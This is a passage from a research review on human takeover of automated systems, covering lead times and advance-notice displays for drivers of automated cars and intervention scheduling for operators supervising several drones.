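In the earlier experiments reviewed in Eriksson's paper, most of which gave drivers only a few seconds' notice, the median takeover time was 2.5 seconds. Drivers can evidently take over faster than they choose to. Those who had been reading a magazine took 1.5 seconds longer, partly because they had to put it down. Eriksson suspects that they also waited until they had switched their attention to the road.

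These times come from unusual trips, in which drivers took over about a dozen times per drive, so they had plenty of practice and could never get far into an article. Someone who has been reading undisturbed for forty minutes might well be slower. An exit has a deadline, though, which would presumably have made some of the slowest drivers take over sooner.

Practice also mattered on real roads. In *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues (2023) studied 20 drivers in rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area. A person secretly simulated the automation, a method known as Wizard of Oz. The drivers took over faster as they gained experience, and their manual driving afterwards showed almost no ill effects from the automated stretch. They also became more relaxed with experience, and most began doing other things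 while the system was on. Rydström and colleagues could not tell how these changes affected the takeovers.

Nearly every motorway trip includes an exit, so regular users would quickly get this kind of practice. Someone who has just bought or rented the car would not have had it yet, so a lead time that suits experienced drivers could be too short for their first few exits.

### A lead time for the average driver

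Eriksson argues that designers should pay more attention to the range of takeover times than to the median. He points out that designers of physical equipment normally try to accommodate everyone from a small woman, at the 5th percentile of size, to a large man, at the 95th. A car that allowed only the median takeover time would give too little notice in about half of takeovers.

Suppose a driver is reading and, after resuming control, needs four seconds to signal and steer onto the slip road. The median takeover time is 6.1 seconds, so a designer planning for the median driver would issue the takeover request 10.1 seconds before the exit.

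Eriksson treats takeover times as roughly log-normal, meaning that they are skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. The second and third rows below come from a log-normal curve fitted to his median and middle range. The last row is the slowest time he recorded for a reader.

| Takeover | Takeover time | Time remaining with a 10.1 s lead time | Lead time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 6.1 s | 0 s | 10.1 s |
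| Slower than 75% | 7.4 s | −1.3 s | 11.4 s |
| Slower than 95% | 9.8 s | −3.7 s | 13.8 s |
| Slowest recorded | 21.0 s | −14.9 s | 25.0 s |

Half of all takeovers would leave less than the full four seconds. The driver in the third row of the table would have 0.3 seconds to steer off the motorway, and the slowest driver would take control about 340 metres past the exit. With about four more seconds of lead time, one takeover in twenty would still come too late.

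This probably understates the problem, because the fitted curve underestimates how often drivers take over very slowly. It predicts a 21-second takeover about once in 100,000 times, but Eriksson saw one in roughly 300. His drivers had no deadline, so some of the slowest takeovers would be faster at a real exit. However, Tan and Zhang's participants did have a deadline, and a tenth of their drives still ended in a missed exit.

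### Fixed and adjustable lead times

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) is the fullest recent survey of takeovers in general. It reviews 100 articles and was published in *Human Factors* in June 2026. The review confirms that takeover times are typically skewed, with some much longer than most. In one large collection of experiments, the overall average was 2.7 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds.

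Researchers have recommended lead times, or "time budgets", of between 5 and 15 seconds, according to Liang and colleagues. The useful range may extend beyond 15 seconds. Of the eleven experiments Liang and colleagues list as examples, eight ended by recommending the longest time tested or something longer, and an experiment that compares only 4 and 7 seconds cannot show whether 20 would be better. Only one of the eleven tested more than 15 seconds. It went up to 60, and the researchers chose 10 as a compromise between safety and efficiency.

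Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed lead time can suit every driver and situation. They propose that the car should predict how long this driver will need and add a margin:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer.

In the listed experiments, the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6.0 seconds beyond an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. The buffer figure is also limited by which budgets researchers happened to test.

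A planned exit is a good place to try such a scheme, because the car can control when it issues the request. If a camera detected that the driver was reading, the car could issue the request several seconds earlier. But drivers take longer to respond when they have more time, so they wait through part of any extra notice. On Tan and Zhang's averages, the buffer reached six seconds only when the lead time was about 17 seconds, because participants were by then taking about 11 seconds to respond.

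Liang and colleagues also expect results to follow an inverted U, improving as the time budget grows and then slowly declining once it becomes needlessly long. This is a hypothesis, and they drew the curve without measuring it. One reason they give for the decline is that a driver may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. That seems less likely at an exit, where she can check the request against her route. Waiting and distraction are more plausible reasons, but the best evidence for them is Tan and Zhang's online experiment, and there are doubts about its 60-second score.

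United Nations rules imply a minimum notice of 520 metres at 130 km/h. Tan and Zhang define lead time as distance divided by the car's current speed, so this comes to about 14 seconds, slightly less than the shortest lead time they recommend. However, their simulated cars were travelling at only 80 to 97 km/h, and a faster car leaves the driver less time to correct a mistake after taking over.

### Staged requests and planned requests

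If drivers get a single request to take over, some will put off an early one and perhaps forget it, but slow drivers will run out of time if it comes late. Wörle, Metz and colleagues (2020) issued several requests in *Sleep in highly automated driving*, a study of takeovers after waking up that included motorway exits and roadworks. According to Tan and Zhang's summary, the requests came 60, 15, 11 and 7 seconds ahead, and an emergency stop followed if the driver still had not responded.

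Takeover times ranged from 3.3 to 50.4 seconds, with an average of 18.8. If those times count from the first request, the slowest driver acted with a little under ten seconds left, between the third and fourth requests. The early request gave drivers who had just woken up time to orient themselves, and the later ones were for anyone who had not responded to it. Wörle and colleagues' results fit the pattern of missed exits, in which a minute's notice was plenty for most drivers but did not help a few. They do not prove that staged requests work better than Tan and Zhang's single request, because the two studies used different drivers, tasks and equipment.

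An adaptive system could combine the two ideas by timing the first request to suit what the driver is doing and keeping the later requests at fixed times. Drivers who have already taken over would not hear the later requests.

Pampel, Large and colleagues (2019) came closest to testing whether it matters that a takeover is planned. In their simulator study, *Getting the driver back into the loop*, drivers got 50 seconds' notice of planned motorway exits and 5 seconds' notice when the system unexpectedly reached its limits, for instance because lane markings were missing. Drivers had more appropriate situation awareness and controlled their speed and following distance better after the longer notice.

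This does not show that planned takeovers go better than unplanned ones, because the planned takeovers also came with ten times the lead time and happened at a different kind of place. An exit has signs, and what the driver must do there is obvious, while a driver who takes over because the lane markings have vanished may need a moment to work out what is wrong. Pampel and colleagues did not test drivers who expected the exit but got only five seconds' notice, so the 45 extra seconds alone could explain the better results.

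## Showing drivers when they will have to take over

Wandtner (2018), in *Non-driving related tasks in highly automated driving*, isolated the effect of foreknowledge by giving 20 drivers in a motorway simulator the same takeover request but only some of them advance notice of it. Earlier experimenters had usually assigned drivers a side task, but Wandtner let them decide whether to take on work that might overlap with a takeover.

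The drivers alternated between automated and manual driving about every 6 km along a 72 km route, always at 120 km/h. Each of the six automated stretches ended at a sharp left-hand bend that the automation could not handle, and the takeover request came eight seconds before the car would have left its lane. Ten drivers saw a display of the whole route that marked the automated stretches in green and showed the distance to the next change. The other ten saw only how much of the route they had completed.

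Drivers could earn money by copying sentences on a tablet beside the steering wheel. They had five seconds to accept or refuse each sentence. A short one (30 characters) earned 10 cents and a long one (90 characters) earned 30 cents, and drivers lost the same amount if they accepted a sentence but did not finish it. Most drivers accepted nearly all the sentences offered during automated driving and few of those offered while they were steering. Four of the sentences came so late in an automated stretch that the takeover request would arrive with about ten characters left to copy.

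### Refusing a task and breaking one off

| Sentence that would overlap with a takeover | Accepted with the route display | Accepted without it |
|---|---|---|
| First (long) | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Second (short) | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Third (short) | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Fourth (long) | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Drivers with the display refused 11 of the 40 sentences they did not have time to finish (28 per cent), while drivers without it refused four of 40 (10 per cent). Drivers with the display also accepted fewer of these sentences than of those they had time to finish. Drivers without it made no such distinction, and this difference between the groups was statistically significant.

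The display made a difference only for the two short sentences. Wandtner suggests that drivers first had to learn how long a sentence took, and that the overlap was easier to see for short sentences because he offered them closer to the bend. The display showed a distance, so drivers had to work out whether they had enough time. By the fourth sentence, the drivers without the display may also have begun to sense when a stretch would end, since every stretch lasted about three minutes.

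The drivers could not postpone a sentence, only refuse it and give up the money. A real text message can usually wait until the next automated stretch, so the display might change more decisions on an ordinary trip.

Drivers who had started a sentence usually kept typing after the takeover request. They entered at least two more characters in 65 per cent of cases with the display and 76 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They finished about half of the interrupted sentences on the way through the bend.

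Texting made the takeovers worse. Drivers who had been texting had at least one wheel outside the lane for 8 per cent of the time between the request and the end of the bend, compared with 0.2 per cent for drivers who had not. The texting drivers returned their hands to the wheel just as quickly but began to steer later. Most of the harm seems to have come from continuing to text after the request. The standard deviation of the car's position in the lane was 20 cm when drivers had no sentence to copy, 23 cm when they stopped at the request and 44 cm when they continued. However, the drivers chose whether to stop, and those who continued may have been less careful in general.

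Wandtner found no significant difference between the two display groups in the takeovers themselves. A difference would have been hard to detect with ten drivers in each. Suppose that texting puts a driver outside her lane for 8 per cent of the time whether or not she has the display, and that she otherwise stays inside it. Across the takeovers that coincided with a sentence, the expected averages are then

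0.90 × 8 = 7.2 per cent without the display, and 0.725 × 8 = 5.8 per cent with it.

The display could thus make takeovers a little safer by preventing some texting, but the experiment did not demonstrate that it did.

It is easier for a driver to refuse a sentence than to abandon one she has already started. If she refuses a short sentence, she only misses the chance to earn ten cents, but if she abandons it ten characters from the end, she loses ten cents and wastes the work she has done. Wandtner attributes the drivers' behaviour to task perseverance, a tendency to finish what one has started that becomes stronger as the end approaches. Money was probably not the only reason, because drivers continued with short sentences at least as often as with long ones, which were worth three times as much.

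Knowing in advance when they will have to take over mainly affects drivers' decision to start. Once the request sounds, drivers know they must take over whether or not they have a display, so the display adds little information.

People do break off a task when the danger is obvious. In Wandtner's third experiment, broken-down cars blocked the lane six or eight seconds ahead, and drivers who were typing on a handheld tablet abandoned the task for good in 54 of 56 takeovers. The bend in the first experiment was much less threatening. Wandtner also tried locking the side task when the car requested a takeover. Drivers put their hands on the wheel sooner but did not take over any faster. Locking is also impossible for some tasks, such as reading a paperback.

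### Choosing work that fits the time left

Wiedemann (2020) gave drivers a wider choice in the last of her three simulator experiments for *Frühzeitige Informationen über Systemgrenzen beim hochautomatisierten Fahren*, a German doctoral thesis on telling drivers early about the limits of automation. Drivers could pick short, medium or long typing tasks, and longer tasks earned more points. Only a short or medium task would fit in the final slot before a takeover. Drivers who chose a long one had to abandon it or let the system cut it off, and lost points either way.

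Every driver tried three displays. One showed the remaining distance throughout the automated stretch, another announced the takeover once as it approached, and the third did both. Some drivers always received the announcement before they chose their final task, and the others always received it after.

When the screen showed the remaining distance, drivers mostly chose long tasks while they had plenty of time, then switched to a short or medium task at the end in all but one case. Drivers who had only the announcement tended to choose shorter tasks than necessary earlier in the stretch. If the announcement came after their final choice, that choice was more often a long task, and they kept working closer to the takeover. This group also typed fewer words overall and found the drive more demanding than drivers who could see the distance.

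The continuous display therefore let drivers do more work and still finish in time. It did not significantly change when they put their hands on the wheel, switched off the automation or began the manoeuvre. Every driver had some kind of advance notice, so this result does not show whether notice is better than none.

Wiedemann also tested what happened when the information was wrong and the takeover request came unexpectedly, with the lane blocked 225 metres ahead. On average, drivers touched the wheel after 46 metres and changed lanes after 180, leaving 45 metres before the blockage. One driver did not change lanes. The type of display again made no significant difference. The test is relevant to the worry that drivers who trust a schedule will stop paying attention between scheduled points, but it cannot show whether they do because it did not include drivers who had never had advance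 notice.

### A display that drivers like

*Preparing Drivers for Planned Control Transitions in Automated Cars* (Holländer and Pfleging, 2018) examines how to display the time remaining before a driver must take over. Each of the 24 participants made three short simulated drives, which included about 90 seconds of automated driving and ended at a motorway exit. On one drive, a bar at the edge of the screen shrank with the remaining distance. On another, a countdown showed the remaining seconds, and on the third there was no advance notice. During the automated driving, participants wrote messages, corrected an email or watched a video on either a smartphone or a tablet mounted like a car's central screen. Every drive used the same takeover request, which combined a message on the windscreen with a series of beeps over ten seconds.

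Eighteen participants (75 per cent) preferred the bar, five preferred the countdown and one wanted neither. The bar also scored highest on a standard usability questionnaire, about five points out of 100 higher than no display. Four of the people who liked it said they could follow it out of the corner of their eye. Two participants found the countdown "pressurizing" and four ignored it. In the laboratory, too, a countdown before an interruption had seemed to distract people from preparing.

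Holländer and Pfleging's results do not support their further conclusion that the displays improved people's driving. They counted a takeover as ideal if the driver reacted within ten seconds, began by steering or braking, kept close to the correct line and reached the exit below 80 km/h. More drives met this standard with a display than without one, but the difference was so small that the p-value was 1, the highest possible. Reaction times, which averaged 2.8 seconds, and workload ratings did not differ significantly either.

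Because all the drives were about equally long, participants may have been able to guess after the first one roughly when the next request would come, even without a display. This would have made any benefit of the displays harder to find.

Drivers' opinions also did not match their driving when the display counted minutes. In *Bringing the Driver Back In-The-Loop*, Marx, Ebinger and colleagues divided 41 drivers among four versions of a dashboard display. One version showed how many minutes of automated driving remained. Another counted down the 15 seconds the driver had to act after a takeover request. A third showed both, and the last showed neither. Drivers played a tablet game while the car drove itself, and each driver took over four times to steer around a stationary vehicle.

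Drivers rated seeing the remaining minutes as highly useful, with or without the final countdown. They gave the countdown alone only a middling score, probably because it starts with the takeover request, too late to help them decide whether to start another game.

At their first takeover, drivers with the combined display looked at the road less than the other groups did, perhaps because the display distracted them. By the fourth, they looked at the road more. Marx and colleagues found no significant differences in reaction time, vehicle handling or any other measure of driving. They point out that the takeover was fairly easy, with little traffic, so a benefit might still appear in a harder situation. The groups were also small, with about ten drivers each.

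### Expected warnings on a test track

Drivers who know the road can know when they will have to take over without being shown on a display. Lotz, Russwinkel and Wohlfarth (2020), in *Take-over expectation and criticality in Level 3 automated driving*, recruited 27 professional truck drivers but had to exclude seven from the analysis, mostly because of problems matching the eye-tracking data to the vehicle data. The drivers took a prototype Mercedes lorry around a 12 km oval in Germany at 90 km/h, with other vehicles on the track. The lorry could drive itself only on the two straights, and on most passes along them the drivers could play a geography quiz.

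A yellow warning with a ten-second countdown appeared at the end of nearly every straight, before a steep bend, so drivers could expect it. Red warnings came unpredictably and meant drivers had to take over as quickly as possible. Some coincided with a sudden jerk of the steering that moved the lorry about 20 cm to the right.

When the yellow warning appeared, drivers whose hands were off the wheel were already looking at the road in 33 of 67 takeovers, compared with one of 53 with the red warning and no jerk. The warning's colour and countdown could not have affected where drivers were looking before it appeared, so this difference is good evidence that they had prepared for a takeover they expected.

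Drivers' responses after the warnings are harder to interpret. Expectation had a highly significant effect on how long drivers took to put their hands on the wheel, but those whose hands were off it had similar averages, 0.71 seconds for the yellow warning and 0.77 for the red. Much of the effect probably came from drivers who were already holding the wheel. Drivers first moved the steering wheel or a pedal 1.22 seconds after the yellow warning and 1.11 seconds after the red, which were not significantly different. However, the yellow warning gave drivers ten seconds to respond and the red one required immediate action, so a well-prepared driver had less reason to hurry after a yellow warning.

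Drivers reacted fastest, in 0.84 seconds, when the steering jerked, although they could not have predicted the jerk. Lotz and colleagues suspect that this was partly an instinctive response to the movement. A short reaction time can therefore indicate either alarm or preparation.

On the last straight, Lotz and colleagues replaced the expected yellow warning with a red one, and drivers made their first movement no faster or slower than they had after the previous yellow warning. Drivers expected a takeover in both cases, so this comparison tests the effect of an unfamiliar signal. Comparing the last red warning with the red warnings in the middle of a straight would have been a better test of foreknowledge, because the signal and the instruction were the same and only the drivers' expectations differed.

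### Knowing what to do as well as when

Drivers who know they must take over in two minutes may still not know whether they will have to brake or change lanes. In her second experiment, Wiedemann examined what a takeover announcement should contain and when it should come, and she recommends that it include the required manoeuvre.

Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, measured the value of such information in a much simpler task. Forty-five people, mostly young adults, watched videos of a car driving on an empty four-lane road. After a few seconds, a coloured cue appeared for 0.75 seconds. An informative cue showed whether the instruction would concern speed or lane, while an uninformative cue showed only that an instruction was coming. The instruction was a sign with a target speed or lane, and participants pressed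 a left or right button to show which way the car's speed or lane had to change.

Participants responded an average of 585 milliseconds after the instruction when the cue was informative and 628 milliseconds when it was not. They made errors about one per cent of the time with either cue. The speed advantage was greatest at the start of the session and shrank with practice, which is encouraging for drivers who seldom take over.

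In half of the trials, participants had to decide between the cue and the instruction whether a string of letters was a real word. This task represented distractions such as a phone call during a takeover. The benefit of an informative cue fell from 50 to 37 milliseconds after the task. Participants also took 31 milliseconds longer on the task after an informative cue, presumably because they were already preparing for the instruction. Berger and colleagues suggest that cars should mute incoming calls during a takeover.

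A car at 120 km/h travels only about 1.4 metres in 43 milliseconds, but the participants had less than a second to prepare and only had to press a button. A driver who learns half a minute ahead that she must move left can look for a gap in the traffic, which should help much more. Berger and colleagues cite an earlier driving study in which indicating the required action sped up takeovers, but they do not give the size of the effect.

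### Separating foreknowledge from lead time

The effects of foreknowledge and lead time are easiest to confuse when a system alerts drivers early. In Wandtner's fourth experiment, all 36 drivers had a display that showed predictable takeovers up to 5 km ahead, or two and a half minutes at 120 km/h. A third of them received only one other signal, a takeover request six seconds before the obstacle. The rest heard a voice announce roadworks or an accident a minute ahead and ask them to take back control. If drivers in one of the groups that heard the voice were still typing half a minute later, it repeated the message.

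Wandtner looked most closely at drivers who were typing on a handheld tablet as they approached a broken-down car. When the six-second takeover request came, about 40 per cent of those with only the display were still typing, compared with one of the twelve who heard a single spoken alert and none of those who heard the repeated alert.

However, the spoken alert was in effect an early takeover request. All the drivers could already see the takeover coming, so the experiment mostly compared lead times of 60 and 6 seconds, although the spoken alert also gave a reason. Drivers who heard it tended either to take over at once or to wait almost until the end. Tan and Zhang's drivers had also taken over at widely varying times when given a minute's notice, which suggested the same split.

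The comparisons in this table differ in whether they changed what drivers knew beforehand, how long they had to respond, or both.

| Comparison | Foreknowledge | Lead time | Effect on the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wandtner: route display or none | Differed | 8 s for everyone | None significant |
| Holländer and Pfleging: bar, countdown or none | Differed | 10 s for everyone | None significant |
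| Marx and colleagues: remaining minutes or none | Differed | 15 s for everyone | No significant difference in driving |
| Wiedemann: continuous distance or one announcement | Began earlier with the continuous display | Same final request | None significant on timing |
| Wandtner: spoken alert added to a display | Available to everyone | 60 s or 6 s | Drivers stopped typing earlier |
| Lotz and colleagues: yellow or red warning | Differed | 10 s or immediate | Hands on the wheel sooner, first movement no faster |
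| Berger and colleagues: informative or uninformative cue | Same timing, different content | 0.75 s for everyone | Button press 43 ms faster |

The first three comparisons isolate the effect of foreknowledge reasonably well, and none found that it significantly improved the takeover. But the experiments were small, the takeovers were easy, and drivers had at least eight seconds to respond. Foreknowledge would probably matter more with less time. Wandtner cites two earlier studies, by Dogan and colleagues and by Larsson, that did report better performance when takeovers were predictable.

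The evidence is stronger for what drivers do before the request. Knowing when they would have to take over, Wandtner's drivers started fewer tasks that they could not finish, and many of the truck drivers looked up before the warning. The lead time cannot explain either result, because both happened before the request began.

### What to put on the display

The strongest case is for showing how much automated driving remains, because drivers use this information to plan. A car can show it as a time or a distance. The distance to a fixed exit is certain and the time varies with traffic, but drivers think of their side tasks in minutes. Wandtner recommends showing both. Holländer and Pfleging recommend a bar with a number beside it, which would let drivers keep track at a glance and read the exact figure when they want to start a side task.

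A display helps only if drivers look at it, so they also need a prompt. For a car travelling at 120 km/h, Wiedemann recommends an announcement about 1,000 metres, or 30 seconds, before the takeover request, along with a continuous display of the remaining distance. Most drivers in her study preferred this combination. Even with the announcement, the request itself must still leave enough time for a safe takeover.

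None of these experiments separated the effect of showing where a takeover will happen from the effect of showing how far away it is. A map or the name of an exit would at least let a driver check the car's prediction against the road signs.

Most of the evidence for telling drivers why they must take over is about what people want. In Wandtner's focus groups, 16 employees of the carmaker Opel asked for a preview of where the automation would be available and for explanations when it changed state. His spoken alerts included the reason, but they also came much earlier than the ordinary request, so their success does not show that including the reason helped. Berger and colleagues mention one study in which more information about a hazard improved drivers' awareness, judged by their eye movements.

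The car should also state the required action when it is not obvious. At a planned exit, drivers can usually work out what to do from the reason for the takeover. But at the roadworks in Wandtner's study, the right-hand lane ended and drivers had to move left and slow to 80 km/h, and the announcement of a "work zone" mentioned neither action.

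## Scheduled decisions for one operator of several drones

Unlike a driver, who has only one car to take over, an operator who supervises several drones may find that two or three need her attention at once. While she handles one, any others that need her have to wait. If the intervention points are known in advance, a planner could space them out, and the operator could prepare for busy periods.

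### Five drones sharing one operator

Suppose that one person supervises five drones, and that each needs 90 seconds of her attention every 15 minutes, perhaps to check a photograph and approve the next leg of the flight. Her utilisation, the share of her time that required interventions take up, is

5 × 90 / 900 = 0.5.

The operator is busy half the time however the intervention points are scheduled, but the schedule determines how long the drones wait. If the planner spaces the points evenly, one comes due every 180 seconds. Each takes her 90 seconds, so she finishes before the next is due and no drone waits. If all five points fall at the same moment, the first drone waits 0 seconds and the others wait 90, 180, 270 and 360, an average of 180 seconds across the five.

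Third, requests may arrive at random. The standard formula assumes that they follow a Poisson process, in which a request is equally likely at any moment, however recently the last one came. Here they arrive once every 180 seconds on average. The formula also assumes that one operator handles requests in order of arrival, that each takes exactly 90 seconds, that switching between drones takes no time, and that the process has run long enough to reach a steady state.

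Let *W* be the average wait. A new request finds the operator busy half the time, and when it does, the intervention in progress has an average of 45 seconds left. That contributes 0.5 × 45 = 22.5 seconds. The new request must also wait for any that are already queuing. One request arrives every 180 seconds and waits for *W* seconds, so the queue contains *W*/180 requests on average. Each takes 90 seconds, which adds *W*/2. Therefore

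*W* = 22.5 + *W*/2, so *W* = 45 seconds.

For any utilisation *u* below 1 and fixed intervention time *s*, the same reasoning gives *W* = *us* / (2(1 − *u*)).

| Timing of the five interventions | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 0 s | 0 s |
| Random | 45 s | No fixed limit |
| Simultaneous | 180 s | 360 s |

The random figure is slightly too high for a fleet of five, because a drone that is already waiting would not normally send a second request. The operator might also prefer simultaneous points, because they would leave her seven and a half minutes free in a row and she might work faster on a group of similar decisions, as players did in McFarlane's fixed-schedule condition.

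The evenly spaced schedule works as planned only if every intervention takes 90 seconds. Suppose the first takes 300 seconds and the rest take 90. The second drone, due at 180 seconds, waits 120 seconds, and the operator finishes with it at 390. The third, due at 360, waits 30 seconds. She finishes with it at 480, a minute before the fourth is due, so she is back on schedule.

It recovers quickly because there are 90 spare seconds between interventions. With nine drones, utilisation would be 0.9 and the gaps would be only 10 seconds. The same overrun would then delay the next 20 interventions, the first by 200 seconds and the last by 10, and it would take 35 minutes to get back on time. A planner who fills the gaps with more drones therefore loses most of the protection against overruns.

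### Four drones on a timeline

In practice, operators also have to deal with unscheduled events. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, studied how much help operators should get with scheduled and unscheduled events. In a simulation they prepared at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for Boeing, one person supervised four drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences.

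The drones flew themselves, but the operator had to authorise each attack. Every target had a 10-second window for arming the weapon, followed by a 20-second window for firing it. If the operator didn't act in time, the chance to attack was lost and the drone circled the target until the operator sent it elsewhere. A 30-minute session had 19 targets, and the original plan brought each drone to its target 30 seconds before the arming window opened.

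These attacks were scheduled intervention points. The unscheduled work was replanning, for instance when a new target or threat appeared, commanders took a target off the list, or a drone broke down. The slower session had seven such events and the busier one had 13, with some arriving two or three to a minute.

Mitchell and colleagues compared four levels of support, each of which displayed the whole schedule in some form.

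| Level | What the operator saw | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | A table of deadlines and arrival times | Listed the next action for each drone |
| Passive | A coloured timeline of the next 15 minutes for each drone | Drew the schedule |
| Active | The same timeline, with busy stretches highlighted | Suggested which deadline to postpone |
| Super active | The same timeline, with a countdown before each action | Armed and fired unless the operator vetoed it |

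Twelve people took part, most of them with military or flying experience. After at least 90 minutes of training, each person completed both sessions at one level of support, so only three people used each level. Their score, out of 1,000, depended mainly on how many targets they correctly destroyed.

In the slower session, the four groups did about equally well. In the busier one, the super active group scored highest and the active group lowest, and the difference between them was statistically significant. The super active group's drones also spent the least time waiting for attention, but only the difference from the manual group was significant at the 5 per cent level.

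The manual and passive groups provide the most relevant comparison for advance notice, because they had the same information in different forms. Their scores did not differ significantly, but the passive group responded faster to chat questions during the mission, which suggests that reading a timeline takes less effort than comparing times in a table. Mitchell and colleagues considered the passive timeline the best overall of the four, since it was the only one without a serious drawback.

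### The cost of automatic firing

With the super active software, the drone attacked after a countdown of up to 30 seconds unless the operator objected, whereas at the other levels she missed a target if she did nothing.

Participants wrongly destroyed eight targets that commanders had taken off the list, seven of them in the busier session. The super active group made more of these errors than the passive and active groups. Mitchell and colleagues attribute this to complacency, because participants left the firing to the computer without watching it closely.

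The evidence for that drawback is weak. The differences between groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.88), and the manual group, which had no automatic firing, made the most errors. The errors also differed in kind, since a manual operator had to press the button to fire on the wrong target, while a super active operator only had to fail to object. Requiring an operator to press the button does not guarantee that she will check the target, particularly when she is busy.

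Super active participants correctly cancelled an attack 13 times. They used the veto button for only five of these and deleted the target from the drone's plan for the other eight, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues take this as evidence that participants understood the situation well. Deleting the target may also have relieved their prospective memory a little, because an operator who does this as soon as the order arrives does not have to remember to object when the countdown begins. This benefit would have been limited, since the order usually came only shortly before the attack was due.

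### When more warning made things worse

The active group's poor results are surprising because its display gave the most help with planning. The software highlighted periods, up to 15 minutes ahead, when several drones would need the operator at once, and suggested postponing one of the deadlines. A planner would do something similar to space out the intervention points in the five-drone example.

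But participants could only ask for a postponement, and the chance of getting it depended on how early they asked:

P(approval) = 1 − e^(−*t*/450),

where *t* is the number of seconds before the deadline. A request 15 minutes ahead had an 86 per cent chance of success, one five minutes ahead had a 49 per cent chance, and one a minute ahead had 12. Participants did not know the formula, but they did know that it was better to ask early.

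The active group tended to make the most requests, and its members often kept asking until the last moment. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that these participants overestimated the small chance of a late approval. Each answer took five seconds, however, so a participant who started a minute before the deadline and kept asking could make about 12 requests. If the simulation decided each request independently, she had about a 58 per cent chance of at least one approval. The bigger problem was that she ignored three other drones for that minute.

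Successful requests could also cause trouble. Postponing one target usually made the drone later for the next, and the software's suggestions sometimes replaced one busy stretch with another. Mitchell and colleagues think the highlighting tempted people to perfect the whole schedule when focusing on the next few minutes would have worked better. The manual group, who could not easily see busy stretches, requested postponements only for deadlines they were about to miss.

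Showing people a future problem is most useful when they can solve it easily. Drivers who could see that a takeover was near could simply not start another sentence, but the drone operators had to rearrange four interdependent schedules while flying the mission. A better version of the system might move the deadlines automatically, within limits that commanders had already approved, or highlight only the next busy stretch.

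The timeline also drew attention away from the map. Passive and active participants often decided what to do by looking for the coloured blocks that marked the next attack, and some flew drones through areas where the enemy could hit them. Others tried to fire because the timeline showed an attack was due, then found that the drone was circling the wrong target. Participants with the table looked at the map more often because they had to compare the listed times with a clock on that screen. A timeline shows operators well in advance when to act, but they also need to see the vehicle's state beside it to know whether the planned action still makes sense.

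### Waiting for attention

Spacing the intervention points can only shorten queues, and queues caused little of the waiting in this experiment. Mitchell and colleagues divided drones' waiting time into three parts: time when the operator was working on the drone, time when it was queuing while she finished with another, and time when she had not realised that it needed her.

| Reason for waiting | Slower session | Busier session |
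|---|---|---|
| Operator was working on that drone | 32% | 17% |
| Operator was busy with another drone | 5% | 11% |
| Operator had not noticed the need | 63% | 72% |

One participant became confused about one drone's route and left it circling for more than seven minutes. During that time, the drone missed its three remaining targets, while he managed two of the other drones successfully. No queueing formula would predict that wait, because he had time to attend to the drone but did not.

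The third category is probably too large. Mitchell and colleagues reconstructed each wait from logs and notes, and used this category for any wait that did not fit the other two. It would therefore include some waits in which an operator had noticed the drone and decided to leave it. Even so, the category is so much larger than the queue that some misclassification would not change the order.

They also found a correlation of −0.89 between this kind of waiting and the mission score. Part of it came from how the two were measured, because a missed target both lost points and added 30 seconds of waiting. The correlation is therefore not strong evidence that lapses of attention caused the low scores, although leaving a drone circling for seven minutes would almost certainly lower a score.

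Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the need to keep track of events limits the number of vehicles one person can supervise, however autonomous the vehicles are. Greater autonomy would presumably raise that limit, since an operator has fewer chances to overlook a drone that needs help once an hour. But the limit will be lower than one calculated from utilisation. In the example with five drones, if the operator takes an average of 60 seconds to notice each request, the wait rises from 45 seconds to 105.

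### Prompts to review a new plan

A later MIT system gave more of the planning to the vehicles. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues describe a network of vehicles that searched for moving targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. The vehicles divided the tasks by automatic auction, each bidding according to how much a task would improve its own plan.

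The operator decided which tasks mattered, directed searches to promising areas and approved the use of weapons. Her guidance improved the network's performance by up to 50 per cent, but did not significantly improve it on tasks that needed fast and precise calculation. The vehicles could continue searching if she did nothing, so her inaction usually made the search worse rather than stopping it.

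The software could plan ten tasks for four vehicles in less than a second. An operator takes much longer to judge whether the new plan is better than the old one, so someone has to decide how often to prompt the operator for a review. Like approving a software agent's action, reviewing a plan takes time even when the operator should accept it. If a review takes 20 seconds, a prompt every minute takes up a third of the operator's time, and a prompt every two minutes takes up a sixth.

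Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, prompted operators to replan at three different rates. They concluded that operators who ignored the prompts and replanned rapidly on their own initiative increased their workload and kept the vehicle network from working at full capacity. One plausible reason is that frequent replanning interrupts vehicles that are already carrying out a reasonable plan.

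That does not show that following the prompts improves performance, because operators chose whether to follow them. Some may have replanned more because their missions were already going badly. An experimenter could test this by preventing a randomly chosen group from replanning between prompts.

The study also compared different replanning rates rather than regular and irregular prompts, so any benefit could have come from less frequent prompts rather than from knowing when the next one was due. A condition with the same number of prompts at unpredictable times would separate these explanations.

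In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Maere, Clare and Cummings (2010) recommend letting operators adjust how often the software generates new plans for approval. An operator could then ask for fewer prompts when busy. She could also set the interval so long that she seldom reviews anything, so a designer would probably want a maximum. Prompts about weapons are different because every weapon release in the MIT system needed approval.

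### Long missions with little to do

The sessions in the 2005 simulation lasted half an hour and kept participants busy. Many real drone missions last eight to twelve hours and give the operator very little to do, so the operator may stop paying attention. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) studied this using a long search, track and destroy mission with an automated planner.

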